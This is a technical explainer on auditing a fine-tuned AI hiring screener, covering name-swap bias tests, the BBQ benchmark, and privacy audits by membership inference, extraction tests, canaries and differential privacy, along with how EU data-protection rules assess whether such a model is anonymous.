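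In the role of an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries $899 higher for the male versions, but Gao and colleagues found that it favoured women by 1.85 points in interview decisions. The salary experiment helps explain this apparent contradiction, because it found no significant advantage for men when only the name, title and pronouns changed.

### Associations and decisions

A model may associate a name with a stereotype without using the stereotype in a decision. Abdullah X (2026) tested this in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* with Chilean surnames linked to the country's elite. Eight models divided 100 probability points among possible schools and universities for each surname. The models then scored applications for jobs, study, research fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the surname.

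Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more points for high-status institutions than common surnames, but its average application scores for the two groups were almost identical. Five of the eight models passed an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.10 standard deviations. The other three results were imprecise or borderline. The correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on scores was 0.20, but eight models are too few to estimate this well.

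Earlier evidence gives reason to expect bias in pain treatment too. Medical records show that doctors in the United States have undertreated pain in minority patients, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different treatment for different groups when tested with Q-Pain, a 2021 dataset. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 newer models in 24 configurations, changing the patient's race and sex either by stating them or by changing the name. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study.

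The study gives stronger evidence of equal treatment for pain ratings than for prescriptions. Every difference in ratings was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. For opioid offers in the Q-Pain cases, the study couldn't rule out a gap of 10 percentage points in nine of 238 comparisons. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same white male reference patient, the share of answers recommending the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

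The results also show why each group needs several names. One model, Gemma 3, gave patients from other groups pain ratings that averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the test, the effect of one name could have looked like a difference between groups.

### What question-and-answer benchmarks add

The Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ, tests whether a model uses stereotypes to fill gaps in its information. A question in this style might describe an older and a younger applicant arriving for an interview, then ask who struggled with the computer. The correct answer is "unknown". In another version, the text identifies who struggled, and the model should name that person even when the answer contradicts the stereotype.

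*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) gives the score for questions without enough information as the share of answers other than "unknown", multiplied by how far those answers lean towards the stereotype. If S answers match the stereotype, A go against it and N is the total, this simplifies to

bias score = (S − A) / N

A model that answers 1,000 such questions with 900 "unknown", 70 stereotypical and 30 anti-stereotypical answers scores 0.04. As with the gap in a paired test, errors in opposite directions can cancel out and give a score of zero. The score is also zero if the model always answers "unknown", as *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) points out, so testers also need the results from questions with enough information. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), a study of a Filipino version, adds that low accuracy on those questions may reflect poor comprehension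 rather than bias.

The wording of the options can also affect the result. In a pilot for *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a version of BBQ for Bangladesh, models almost never chose a literal translation of "unknown", so the researchers replaced it with "not enough information". A tester who kept the literal translation might have mistaken the models' avoidance of an awkward phrase for prejudice.

BBQ can cover many groups with few resources and compare successive models, but it doesn't measure hiring decisions. Developers still use it. In its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic includes a BBQ section and says the model performs similarly to its predecessors on prompts about bias and integrity. Anthropic says the same of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

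### A defensible protocol

The employer should first test the answer format that recruiters use, in this case "advance" or "do not advance", and then test others. The model's probability for each answer can reveal an effect too small to change the advice. If recruiters might ask the screener to rank applicants, the testers also need to check rankings, mixing applications of different quality and randomising their order.

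The testers assign several names per group at random and check that every group receives the same applications. They also submit some applications twice under the same name to measure how much the results vary by chance. They record the model version and the date, because a result can go out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found that a model's pattern of bias was significantly different a year later, even though its identifier was the same.

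The testers next plant a disparity to check that the analysis detects it. In a copy of the results for the 2,000 pairs, they randomly select 60 pairs in which both versions advanced and change the group B result to "do not advance". The analysis should show group B's advancement rate falling by 3 percentage points. This checks only the calculations. To check the whole system, they can instruct a test copy of the screener to penalise certain names. If the penalty doesn't show up in the screener's advice, the software may be removing names before they reach the model.

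Finally, the report should state the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. For a paired test with 80% power, this is approximately

2.8 × √(d / n)

where n is the number of pairs and d is the share in which the advice differs. If the advice differs in 6% of pairs, as it did for GPT-3.5-turbo, the limit is about 1.5 percentage points for all 2,000 applications and 2.8 points for the 600 from qualified people.

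## Privacy audits: measuring what a trained model reveals about its data

A privacy audit measures what the screening model reveals about people who applied in earlier years, whose applications the employer used to fine-tune it. The most direct method uses canaries, which are artificial records that auditors add to the training data.

### Memorisation, membership inference and extraction

A model generalises when it learns what many records have in common, such as that nurses list a registration number, and memorises when it also retains details of a single record, such as one nurse's number. Memorisation can occur when a model is too complex or trains for too long on limited data, according to *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call by the French data protection regulator, CNIL, for volunteers to test auditing software it is helping to develop.

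Membership inference uses a model's greater confidence on its training records to infer whether a particular record was among them. It works only if the attacker already has the record or something close to it. Extraction recovers content that the attacker doesn't have. To test for it, auditors usually give the model the beginning of a training record and check whether it produces the rest. They run both attacks because membership inference can succeed on a record that the model doesn't reproduce.

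The result of an extraction test depends on the number of tries. If p is the chance that the model outputs the hidden text in one attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds. Auditors who can see the model's probabilities can calculate p without making any attempts, by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

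*PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) tried this on the language model Pythia-12B with 10,000 emails from Enron, a US energy company whose internal emails became public during a federal investigation. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens of each email and checked whether it produced the next 50. When the model chose its words partly at random, a single attempt recovered the text for 2% of the emails. But p, the chance of success on each attempt, was above 1% for 6.8% of the emails, so an attacker with a hundred tries per email would probably recover most of those.

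### Simple loss comparisons and reference models

A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. The simplest form of membership inference sets a loss threshold and classifies any text below it as training data. This takes little compute because it needs only the model under test, but it can misclassify easily predicted texts, which have low loss even if the model was not trained on them.

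Suppose the screener has a loss of 2.0 on a stock cover letter and 3.1 on a letter about keeping bees in a remote village, while similar models that never saw either letter have losses of 2.0 and 3.6. The screener predicts the stock letter no better than those models do, but it predicts the beekeeper's letter noticeably better, which suggests that the beekeeper's letter was in its training data. Comparing only the screener's own losses would point to the stock letter instead, because its loss is lower.

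These other models are called reference models, or shadow models. In the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), the auditors train many of them, with each record in the training data of about half of them. For each record, they fit one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on it and another to the scores from models that didn't. They check which curve better matches the score from the model under test. A version that needs less compute trains only models that exclude the record.

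Auditors often summarise an attack by its AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random training record higher than a random record from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5. In a test by Melis and colleagues on an image classifier, full LiRA with seven reference models reached 0.61 and the lower-compute version reached 0.53. RMIA, a newer attack designed to work with few reference models, reached 0.57 with three.

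Training reference models for language models takes a lot of compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 of them, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to test how well LiRA could work. LiRA's AUC rose with the number of reference models but barely changed between 128 and 256. The AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model trained with one pass over a standard-sized training set. Repeating data helped the attack. When a small model was trained with two passes over half as much data, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

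A test that needs less computation may show whether a full attack is worth running. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) used a model's losses on training and test data to predict what share of training records LiRA would detect. Across five sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, the predictions were typically within about 2 percentage points of LiRA's actual results. This method estimates the vulnerability of the whole model, not of any particular person in the data.

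Auditors of a fine-tuned model can use the same model before fine-tuning as a reference. The earlier model was trained on ordinary language but not on the private records, so any improvement in predicting a record comes from fine-tuning. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses this reference and needs only two passes per text, one through each model. An earlier attack, which compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself, needs about 101 passes per text.

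The records outside the training data must also resemble those inside it. Hayes and colleagues warn that some earlier studies reported an AUC of around 0.8 by comparing old texts with texts written after training ended. Such an attack may only be detecting when a text was written. If the employer compared applications from 2023 with applications from 2026, a mention of a recent software product could reveal that an application was not in the training data. Randomly dividing one set of artificial records avoids this problem.

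### Differential privacy and the meaning of epsilon

An audit measures leakage after training, whereas differential privacy limits it in advance. A training process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Including your record in the training data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε is zero and δ is negligible, the trained model reveals almost nothing about whether your record was included. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, but usually also more noise in training and a less accurate model.

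The definition also limits membership inference. The table leaves out δ and shows the highest share of training records that any attack could detect while wrongly flagging 1% of records outside the training set.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 148 | 99% |

By this measure, an ε of 5 guarantees very little, but the methods used in practice can protect data much better than the worst case that ε allows. If a method adds just enough bell-curve noise to meet an ε of 5 with a δ of 1 in 100,000, the same attacker can detect only about 11% of training records. A single value of ε can therefore make a method look weaker than it is. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's guidance on judging these guarantees.

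The usual method for training a model this way is DP-SGD. Each training record produces a gradient, a set of small changes to the model's weights that would improve its prediction of that record. DP-SGD shrinks ("clips") any gradient that exceeds a fixed size, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. Clipping limits each record's influence but gives no mathematical guarantee without the noise, which hides the influence that remains.

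The differential privacy guarantee covers one record at a time. If someone's details appear in k records, the ε for that person can be as high as k times the stated value. An applicant who applied every year for ten years has much weaker protection than one who applied once.

Auditors can also work backwards from an attack. If it detects a share TPR of the training records and wrongly flags a share FPR of the others, then

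ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) / FPR]

An attack that detects 20% of training records at a 1% false positive rate implies an ε of at least 3. If the developer promised an ε of 1, either the promise is false or the result is due to sampling error. A failed attack sets no upper limit on ε, because a better attack might succeed.

### A canary audit, step by step

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit developed at Google. The audit uses canaries written by a language model to test a model fine-tuned on private data.

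1. The auditors prompt the original model to write canaries in the same format as the private records. They set a high temperature to make the wording unusual. They don't need to see any private data, and they can read, repeat and share the canaries without exposing anyone.
2. They divide the canaries at random into two equal sets, one to plant in the training data and one to hold back.
3. They fine-tune the model on the private data and the planted canaries. Mitchell and colleagues recommend doing this in the run that produces the model for release, so that the audit covers the model people will use.
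4. They score every canary c by how much more probable it became during fine-tuning: s(c) = log P(c | fine-tuned model) − log P(c | original model). Subtracting the second term keeps easily predicted text from looking memorised.
5. They choose a threshold and flag every canary that scores above it. The share of planted canaries flagged is the true positive rate, and the share of held-back canaries flagged is the false positive rate.
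6. They test extraction by giving the fine-tuned model the first 50 tokens of each canary and asking for the next 10. They count how many planted canaries it completes, exactly or with up to five edits, and subtract the number of held-back canaries it completes equally well.

The held-back canaries show how often the attack would succeed without any memorisation. A model might predict that "I look forward to hearing" continues with "from you" even if it was never trained on the letter.

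The leakage measure, μ (mu), combines the two detection rates from step 5:

μ = max |Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)|

Φ⁻¹(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area under the curve to its left, and "max" means the largest value over the thresholds tested. μ can be pictured as the distance, in standard deviations, between two bell curves, one for the scores of held-back canaries and one for those of planted canaries. At a 1% false positive rate, a μ of 1 corresponds to detecting 9% of planted canaries, a μ of 2 to 37% and a μ of 3 to 75%.

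Because μ is the largest of many values, it will usually be slightly above zero even if nothing has leaked. To limit this effect, Mitchell and colleagues use only thresholds that leave at least 30 canaries on each side and calculate a confidence interval by resampling the scores.

### Which canaries leaked most

In their main experiments, Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on about 466,000 Enron emails. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights instead of the whole model. Each set contained 3,000 canaries. In the main results, each planted canary appeared ten times, so canaries made up 6.4% of the training data. The researchers used this much canary data to get clear measurements and say a real audit might use less.

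One study compared canaries that a language model wrote at six temperatures with five other kinds, including real emails, random tokens and a template filled with invented personal details. At a temperature of 0.8, the model wrote a plausible message about a delayed propane delivery. At 2.0, a message began with a trader's report but soon broke down into unrelated words.

Membership inference on the fine-tuned model detected the strangest of these canaries most easily. It perfectly separated planted from held-back canaries among those generated at the highest temperatures. Fully random tokens were much harder to detect unless they appeared 30 times, probably because the small set of LoRA weights had trouble learning them. In the completion test, canaries from moderate temperatures (0.8 to 1.5) leaked most, since a model is more likely to generate text that resembles normal language.

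The best temperature also depended on how many weights the fine-tuning could change. In a smaller Gemma model, it was around 0.8 to 1.0 for the smallest LoRA setting and 2.0 for the largest. An auditor who copies canaries from another project may therefore miss leakage that better-matched ones would reveal.

In an experiment with DP-SGD and very little noise, only canaries written at a raised temperature gave a μ above 1.35, the level that Mitchell and colleagues consider concerning. A μ of 1.35 corresponds to detecting 75% of planted canaries at a 25% false positive rate. Auditors using any of the older kinds of canary would have concluded that the model leaked less than this.

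For the screener, unusual canaries approximate the worst case, such as an applicant with a very uncommon career, while ordinary-looking ones give better evidence about typical applicants. The employer could plant both and report the results separately.

### Leaks through synthetic data

Some organisations keep a fine-tuned model private and release only synthetic data, which are artificial records written by the model. The employer might give a software supplier artificial applications instead of real ones. To test how much such data reveal, Mitchell and colleagues had each fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma on those emails and scored the original canaries on this "attack model". Even if no synthetic email copies a canary, many emails may contain faint traces of it, and the attack model combines them.

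The table shows results for canaries planted ten times. The older method used for comparison only counts how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in the synthetic data.

| Canary | μ, token-pair method | μ, attack model | Detected by attack model at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real email | 0.23 | 1.45 | 12% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.87 | 17% |
| Temperature 2.0 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 33% |
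| Temperature 3.0 | 0.18 | 2.52 | 24% |
| Random tokens | 0.20 | 0.61 | 2% |

For most kinds of canary, the token-pair results are little better than chance, so an auditor using that method might have approved the data for release. The attack model could also complete some canaries, although it had trained only on synthetic emails.

Releasing synthetic data was still considerably safer than releasing the model. Repetition mattered here too, and μ fell to between 0.26 and 0.70 for the kinds of canary tested when each appeared three times instead of ten. Mitchell and colleagues always used 100,000 synthetic emails, so they didn't measure the effect of using more or fewer.

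### How the design of a canary changes the result

Canaries also have to resemble real records in how the model learns from them. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' questions. Each canary was a question from an invented customer, and the correct reply included a four-digit code. One version of the question also contained the code, and another had it blacked out.

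They measured memorisation by exposure. After training, they hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. If the true code has rank r,

exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(r)

A code ranked first has an exposure of 13.29, and a code the model has never seen typically has an exposure of about 1. When the code was blacked out during training, the median exposure reached 13.29 after 16 appearances. When the question included the code, the median stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances, because the model had learned to copy the code from the question and could answer without memorizing it.

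Exposure also depended on when the canaries appeared in training. With eight appearances and a constant learning rate (the size of each training step), median exposure was 3.68 for canaries early in training and 13.29 for those near the end. When the learning rate fell during training, it was 8.76 for early canaries and 1.32 for late ones. How often other canaries appeared also affected exposure. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times, but 13.29 when some of the others appeared more often.

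Schwarzschild and colleagues advise auditors to test with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by another secret, and to report when the canaries appeared and how the learning rate changed. The employer should therefore spread its canaries through the training data and put the invented details where real applicants' details appear. If it trains the model to predict only "advance" or "do not advance", it shouldn't use canaries from a run that also trains the model to predict the application's text.

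### When personal details appear more than once

People who reapply leave the same phone number in several applications. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how repetition affects extraction. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times, in the training data of four small models. The attacker knew the text that came before each detail and asked the model to continue it.

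The table gives the share extracted after ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over three training runs. The last two columns show the lowest tested number of repetitions at which the attack extracted at least half.

| Model | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times | 50 times | Half extracted, ordinary training | Half extracted, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16% | 64% | 95% | 100% | 10 | 50 |
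| Gemma-2-2B | 47% | 88% | 94% | 100% | 10 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 1% | 8% | 62% | 50 | 50 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 6% | 46% | Not reached | Not reached |

Each frequency level had used different details, so Noor and colleagues checked whether the details themselves caused the trend. They planted the same 50 details in Gemma-2's training data at different frequencies. The extraction rate rose from 0% when the details appeared once to 90% when they appeared ten times.

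Training settings explain much of the large apparent difference in safety between the models in the table. All four were trained with the same learning rate. In a separate experiment with settings chosen for each model's task performance, the attack extracted 94% of details repeated ten times from Gemma-3 and 96% from VaultGemma after ordinary training. Gemma-3 also revealed about 30% of details that appeared only once, though this figure varied widely between runs. VaultGemma's original training was differentially private, which protects the data used in that stage but not records added later. An employer therefore can't look up a safe number of repetitions for its model and has to test its own training run.

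Clipping without noise only delayed extraction in LLaMA and Gemma-2, and at 50 repetitions the attack still extracted everything from both. In Gemma-3, clipping raised extraction from 62% to 83%.

With DP-SGD at an ε of 5, the attack extracted nothing from any model at any level, and ten random attempts per detail also failed. This result is stronger than the formal guarantee, which weakens to an ε of up to 250 for a detail that appears 50 times and so gives that detail no protection. The evidence for the most repeated details is also limited. Each of the three runs had 80 of them, so by the rule of three the true extraction rate for a model could still be about 1%, even if the runs count as independent.

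Noor and colleagues found that private training made the models less accurate at sorting news stories by topic and at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | News, ordinary | News, private | Sentences, ordinary | Sentences, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
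| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

The sentence task has three possible answers, so VaultGemma's 32.4% is no better than guessing. Better settings can reduce the loss of accuracy. In the experiment with settings chosen for each model, Gemma-3's score on the sentence task fell from 80.6% to 72.4%, about half the drop in the table. Accuracy was similar at ε values of 3, 5 and 8, and no extraction succeeded at any of them. An 8-point loss would still lower the screener's accuracy from 86% to 78%, below its tolerance, and the loss may differ between groups of applicants.

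### Tools for auditors

Melis and colleagues at Meta developed PrivacyGuard, a free, open-source tool that includes LiRA, RMIA, lighter attacks that need no extra models, and extraction tests for language models. It also converts attack results into a lower bound on ε. One of its methods accounts for the way canaries planted in the same training run can affect each other's results.

ML Privacy Meter is an alternative that also runs membership inference and estimates ε. DP-Auditorium looks for mistakes in software that is supposed to be differentially private, but it must run the process tens of times, which is impractical for large models. ML-Doctor and Amulet cover a wider range of attacks but don't estimate ε. For language models, *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) points to PrivAuditor, which tests adapted models, and LLM-PBE, which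 covers pretraining, fine-tuning and use.

European regulators often expect developers to show that a model resists privacy attacks before treating it as anonymous, but the tools for testing this still require expertise. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced a joint project with other French public bodies to build a library of standard tests, because the research was scattered and existing code often needed a lot of work before a company could use it. The partners scheduled trials with volunteer organisations from April 2026 and planned to publish the library later that year.

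An employer with one fine-tuned model can start by comparing it to the original model, which takes little compute. Reference models are worth training if auditors need to know about particular real applications, because they show how hard each application is to predict for a model that wasn't trained on it.

### The screener's results

In this example, whose results are invented, the employer commissions a canary audit of its screener. Fine-tuning trains the screener to predict the text of each application as well as the recommendation. The auditors write 2,000 applications from invented people, each with an invented reference number. They add 1,000 of these, chosen at random, to the fine-tuning data and hold back the rest.

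Before training, they decide to measure detection at a 1% false positive rate. They therefore set the threshold so that it flags 10 of the 1,000 held-back canaries. It also flags 120 of the planted ones, or 12%. At this threshold,

μ = Φ⁻¹(0.12) − Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −1.175 + 2.326 ≈ 1.15

The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 1.4, which is clear evidence that the model retains traces of individual applications. Searching all thresholds for the largest value, as Mitchell and colleagues do, might give a higher figure. The same detection rates imply an ε of at least ln(0.12/0.01), or about 2.5, before allowing for sampling error.

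How much an outsider could learn from a flagged application depends on how likely the person already was to have applied. In the audit, 120 of the 130 flagged canaries were in the training data. But an outsider with a copy of the model might test the CVs of 10,000 people, of whom only 100 had applied. If real applications behave like the canaries, the attack would flag about 12 of those 100 and 99 of the others, so only 11% of the flags would be correct. A flag would be much more informative about one colleague whom the outsider already suspected of applying.

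The auditors then give the model the first part of each planted application in an ordinary prompt and ask it to continue. It reproduces none of the 1,000 reference numbers, so by the rule of three, the true extraction rate for this attack is below about 0.3%. The employer's tolerance is 0.5%, so the screener passes. The assessors set no tolerance for membership inference, so they record the μ of 1.15 alongside the pass and must decide separately whether that risk is acceptable.

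## What a privacy audit can and cannot establish

The screener's audit detected some of the planted canaries but extracted none of their reference numbers. The detection proves a leak, because the model must retain traces of individual applications. The failed extraction shows only that one method didn't work. A different prompt or a newer technique might succeed. The 0.3% upper limit on the extraction rate accounts for chance in the choice of canaries but not for better attacks.

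Differential privacy limits every attack, including those nobody has invented, because the guarantee applies to the training process. The guarantee holds only if the software clips gradients, adds noise and selects training records exactly as the proof requires. The employer trained the screener without differential privacy, so no such limit applies.

### Lower and upper bounds on leakage

It is usually impossible to calculate the true ε of a training process, but a mathematical proof gives an upper bound and a successful attack gives a lower bound. Suppose the employer retrains the screener with a proven ε of 8, and a new audit gives a lower bound of 2.5. If we ignore δ, including one application in the training data can change the probability of some result by a factor of at least 12 (e^2.5), but never by more than about 3,000 (e^8).

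*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji et al., 2026) explains why the two bounds can differ. The proof may be loose, for example because converting between mathematical definitions loses precision. Standard proofs also assume that the attacker sees every intermediate version of the model, while most real attackers see only the final one or its answers. Alternatively, the audit may be weak, because finding the true ε would require the worst possible dataset, canary and attack.

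Sample size also limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can establish. Suppose an attack flagged all 1,000 of the employer's planted canaries and none of the 1,000 held back. By the rule of three, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and the true positive rate as low as 99.7%. The lower bound on ε would then be about ln(0.997/0.003), or 5.8. An audit of this size could not establish a higher value even if the model had stored every application word for word.

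A gap between an audit's lower bound on leakage and the proven upper bound may mean that the model leaks less than the proof allows, or that the auditors missed something. Earlier audits of DP-SGD had produced lower bounds within about 30% of the upper bound, which suggested that the proofs were not very loose. Modi and colleagues then added a filter that drops unusual-looking records during training. The upper bound stayed the same, but the lower bound fell in all their tests with planted records, known as canaries, sometimes to almost zero. They conclude that either the filtered training leaks less or existing audits miss some of the leakage. Canaries are often unusual records, so a filter that catches them also removes much of the auditors' evidence.

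Developers have a strong reason to hope that the true ε is well below the proven one, because training a model to a low proven ε makes it less accurate. Modi and colleagues cite results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in which the best model with an ε of about 1 was 60% accurate, compared with over 99% without privacy protection. Accuracy above 80% required an ε of about 8.

If an audit's lower bound on privacy leakage exceeds the claimed upper bound by more than sampling error can explain, the proof, the software or an assumption is wrong. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) compares the audited leakage of several published implementations with their claimed guarantees. Its most precise method needs too much computation for large datasets, so the organisations with the most data may have to rely on weaker audits.

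### Detection and extraction can disagree

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that how easily a record can be detected does not control how easily it can be extracted, or vice versa. In one experiment, they trained a model so that each secret was hidden among 256 almost equally likely candidates. A loss-based test perfectly separated the secrets from text outside the training data, but sixteen guesses found the secret in only 1 of 16 trials, as expected by chance. They also showed that an audit based only on a model's loss can miss a record that someone can recover. No single audit they tried caught every leak they had planted.

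Extraction tests have a further weakness if the secret is easy to guess. Suppose a secret has N equally likely values and the attacker can make m guesses. With a negligible δ, differential privacy limits the chance of success to

e^ε × m / N

To keep the attacker's chance of guessing correctly at or below a chosen risk τ, the number of possible values N must be at least m × e^ε / τ, where m is the number of guesses. For an ε of 4, one guess and a risk of 10%, N must be at least about 546. A random four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so the attacker's chance is at most 0.55%. For a month of birth, the calculated limit is above 100%, so it does not restrict the attacker's chance.

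Che and colleagues tested this threshold with a model trained at an ε of 4. The model leaked no canaries, but guessing alone reproduced 32.1% of those below the threshold and none of the 39 above it. A correct answer on a canary below the threshold would therefore have been poor evidence of memorisation. The employer's invented reference numbers need to be random for the same reason, since an attacker who has seen a few numbers from a sequence can guess the rest.

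In another experiment, Che and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model with ε from 0.05 to 16 and canaries repeated up to eight times, and found no measurable memorisation in any of 28 settings. Without differential privacy, their memorisation score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.007 for canaries that appeared once to 0.552 for those repeated eight times. But for a single record, the differential privacy guarantee allows a score of up to 0.46 when ε is 1, and more than 0.96 when ε is above 4. A score near zero at those settings is encouraging about that model, but it is a weak test of whether the guarantee holds.

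### Auditing a finished model without canaries

An employer that buys a finished model can't plant canaries in its training data. It could compare known training records with others, but the two sets may differ in date, style or subject. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that "blind" methods have performed far better than published attacks on the same benchmarks. Blind methods never query the model, so they can only be detecting differences between the two sets of text.

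Researchers can avoid this problem with open models. Wang and colleagues take a version of the model saved partway through training and compare the data used up to that point with the data used afterward. Both sets come from the same distribution. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches the two sets on text quality, date and vocabulary, and includes a deliberately mismatched version to show how much the mismatch matters. Neither approach helps a buyer who has no access to the training data.

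*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses random strings already in the data, such as shortened web addresses and the long codes that identify versions of software. The auditor still needs a sample of the data being audited, but not a second set for comparison. For each real identifier, the auditor generates 127 others in the same format and ranks all 128 by the strength of the evidence that the model was trained on them. If the model was not trained on the real identifier, that identifier is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

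A single identifier gives little evidence of whether a model was trained on a dataset. For Pythia-12B, a simple loss comparison had an AUC of 0.586 on identifiers from the training data and 0.503, close to chance, on unseen ones. Combining several attacks on 100 identifiers worked much better. Across four models, Rossi and colleagues recognised the training data in all 31 comparisons and raised no false alarms in the seven with unseen data. The generated strings must match the format of the real identifiers exactly, because even a difference in capitalisation can cause false alarms.

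The same method can give a lower bound on ε. If each real identifier is one of c candidates, differential privacy limits the chance of picking it correctly to

e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε)

One experiment used 197 identifiers. With two candidates for each, even a perfect score would establish only that ε is at least 4.2, at 95% confidence and ignoring δ. With 32 candidates, the lower bound would be 7.6. More candidates therefore help when ε is large, but Rossi and colleagues found that fewer work better when ε is small, because picking one string out of 32 is harder.

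Natural identifiers are best at showing that a model was trained on a particular dataset. They don't show whether the model will reveal a particular applicant's cover letter, which is much less random than a software code. The employer could use natural identifiers to test its screener if its software had given every past application a random reference and left it in the text.

An organisation that trains its own model but doesn't want to add canaries can instead use the method in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine, 2025), which scores every record during training by how far its gradient differs from those of the other records in the same batch. The higher a record's total score, the higher the upper bound on how much the finished model can reveal about whether that record was in the data.

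In a test of the score, GPT-2 was fine-tuned on 200 well-known facts and 200 absurd statements. An extraction attack recovered all of the 20 highest-scoring sentences, compared with 5 and 9 in two random samples of 20. Scoring made training about 12% slower. The employer could use such scores to find the applicants most at risk and remove their records before training again, although a low score doesn't rule out a correct guess.

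### The European legal test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data. If the screener's model is not anonymous, the employer needs a legal basis for using it, must keep it secure, and must let past applicants exercise their rights over their data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, sets a two-part test for models trained on personal data in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The chance of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the chance of obtaining such data through queries, whether intentionally or not. Both conditions must hold for every person, given all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. An internal model may need less testing than a public one,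 but the assessment must still consider people who gain access without permission.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the board adopted for public consultation on 7 July, gives three criteria. Data that meet all three count as anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. The draft doesn't link audit results to specific criteria, but these are the closest matches for the screener.

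| Criterion | What it requires | Closest measurement | Screener's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No unique combination of details relates to one person | Share of canaries extracted | 0 of 1,000 |
| No linkage | Nobody can match a record to other data about the same person | Share of extracted details that match one person elsewhere | Not measured |
| No inference | Nobody can draw a significant conclusion about a person that depends on that person's record | Detection rate for membership inference | 12%, at 1% false positives |

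Inference is usually the most relevant criterion for a model because, as the EDPB opinion notes, models don't usually contain separate records that someone could isolate or link. The draft guidelines suggest testing whether an inference still works after the person's record is removed from the original data. Canary audits make almost the same comparison by scoring planted records against held-back ones. The draft guidelines also name membership inference, such as working out from a supposedly anonymous dataset that someone called Alex belongs to a rowing club.

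None of these measurements has a legal threshold. The EDPB says the likelihood of identifying someone must be "insignificant", though not necessarily zero, and gives no number. The employer's 0.5% tolerance for extraction may be too high. If the employer had trained the model on 20,000 applications, 0.5% would be 100 people, and under the draft an attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person.

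The attacker must also be confident enough in the result to treat that person differently. A membership inference flag is weak evidence when an outsider tests thousands of CVs and few of them belong to past applicants. But if the outsider already thought there was a 50% chance that a colleague had applied, a flag would raise that probability to 92%, assuming real applications behave like the canaries. The employer would therefore struggle to defend a claim that the model is anonymous.

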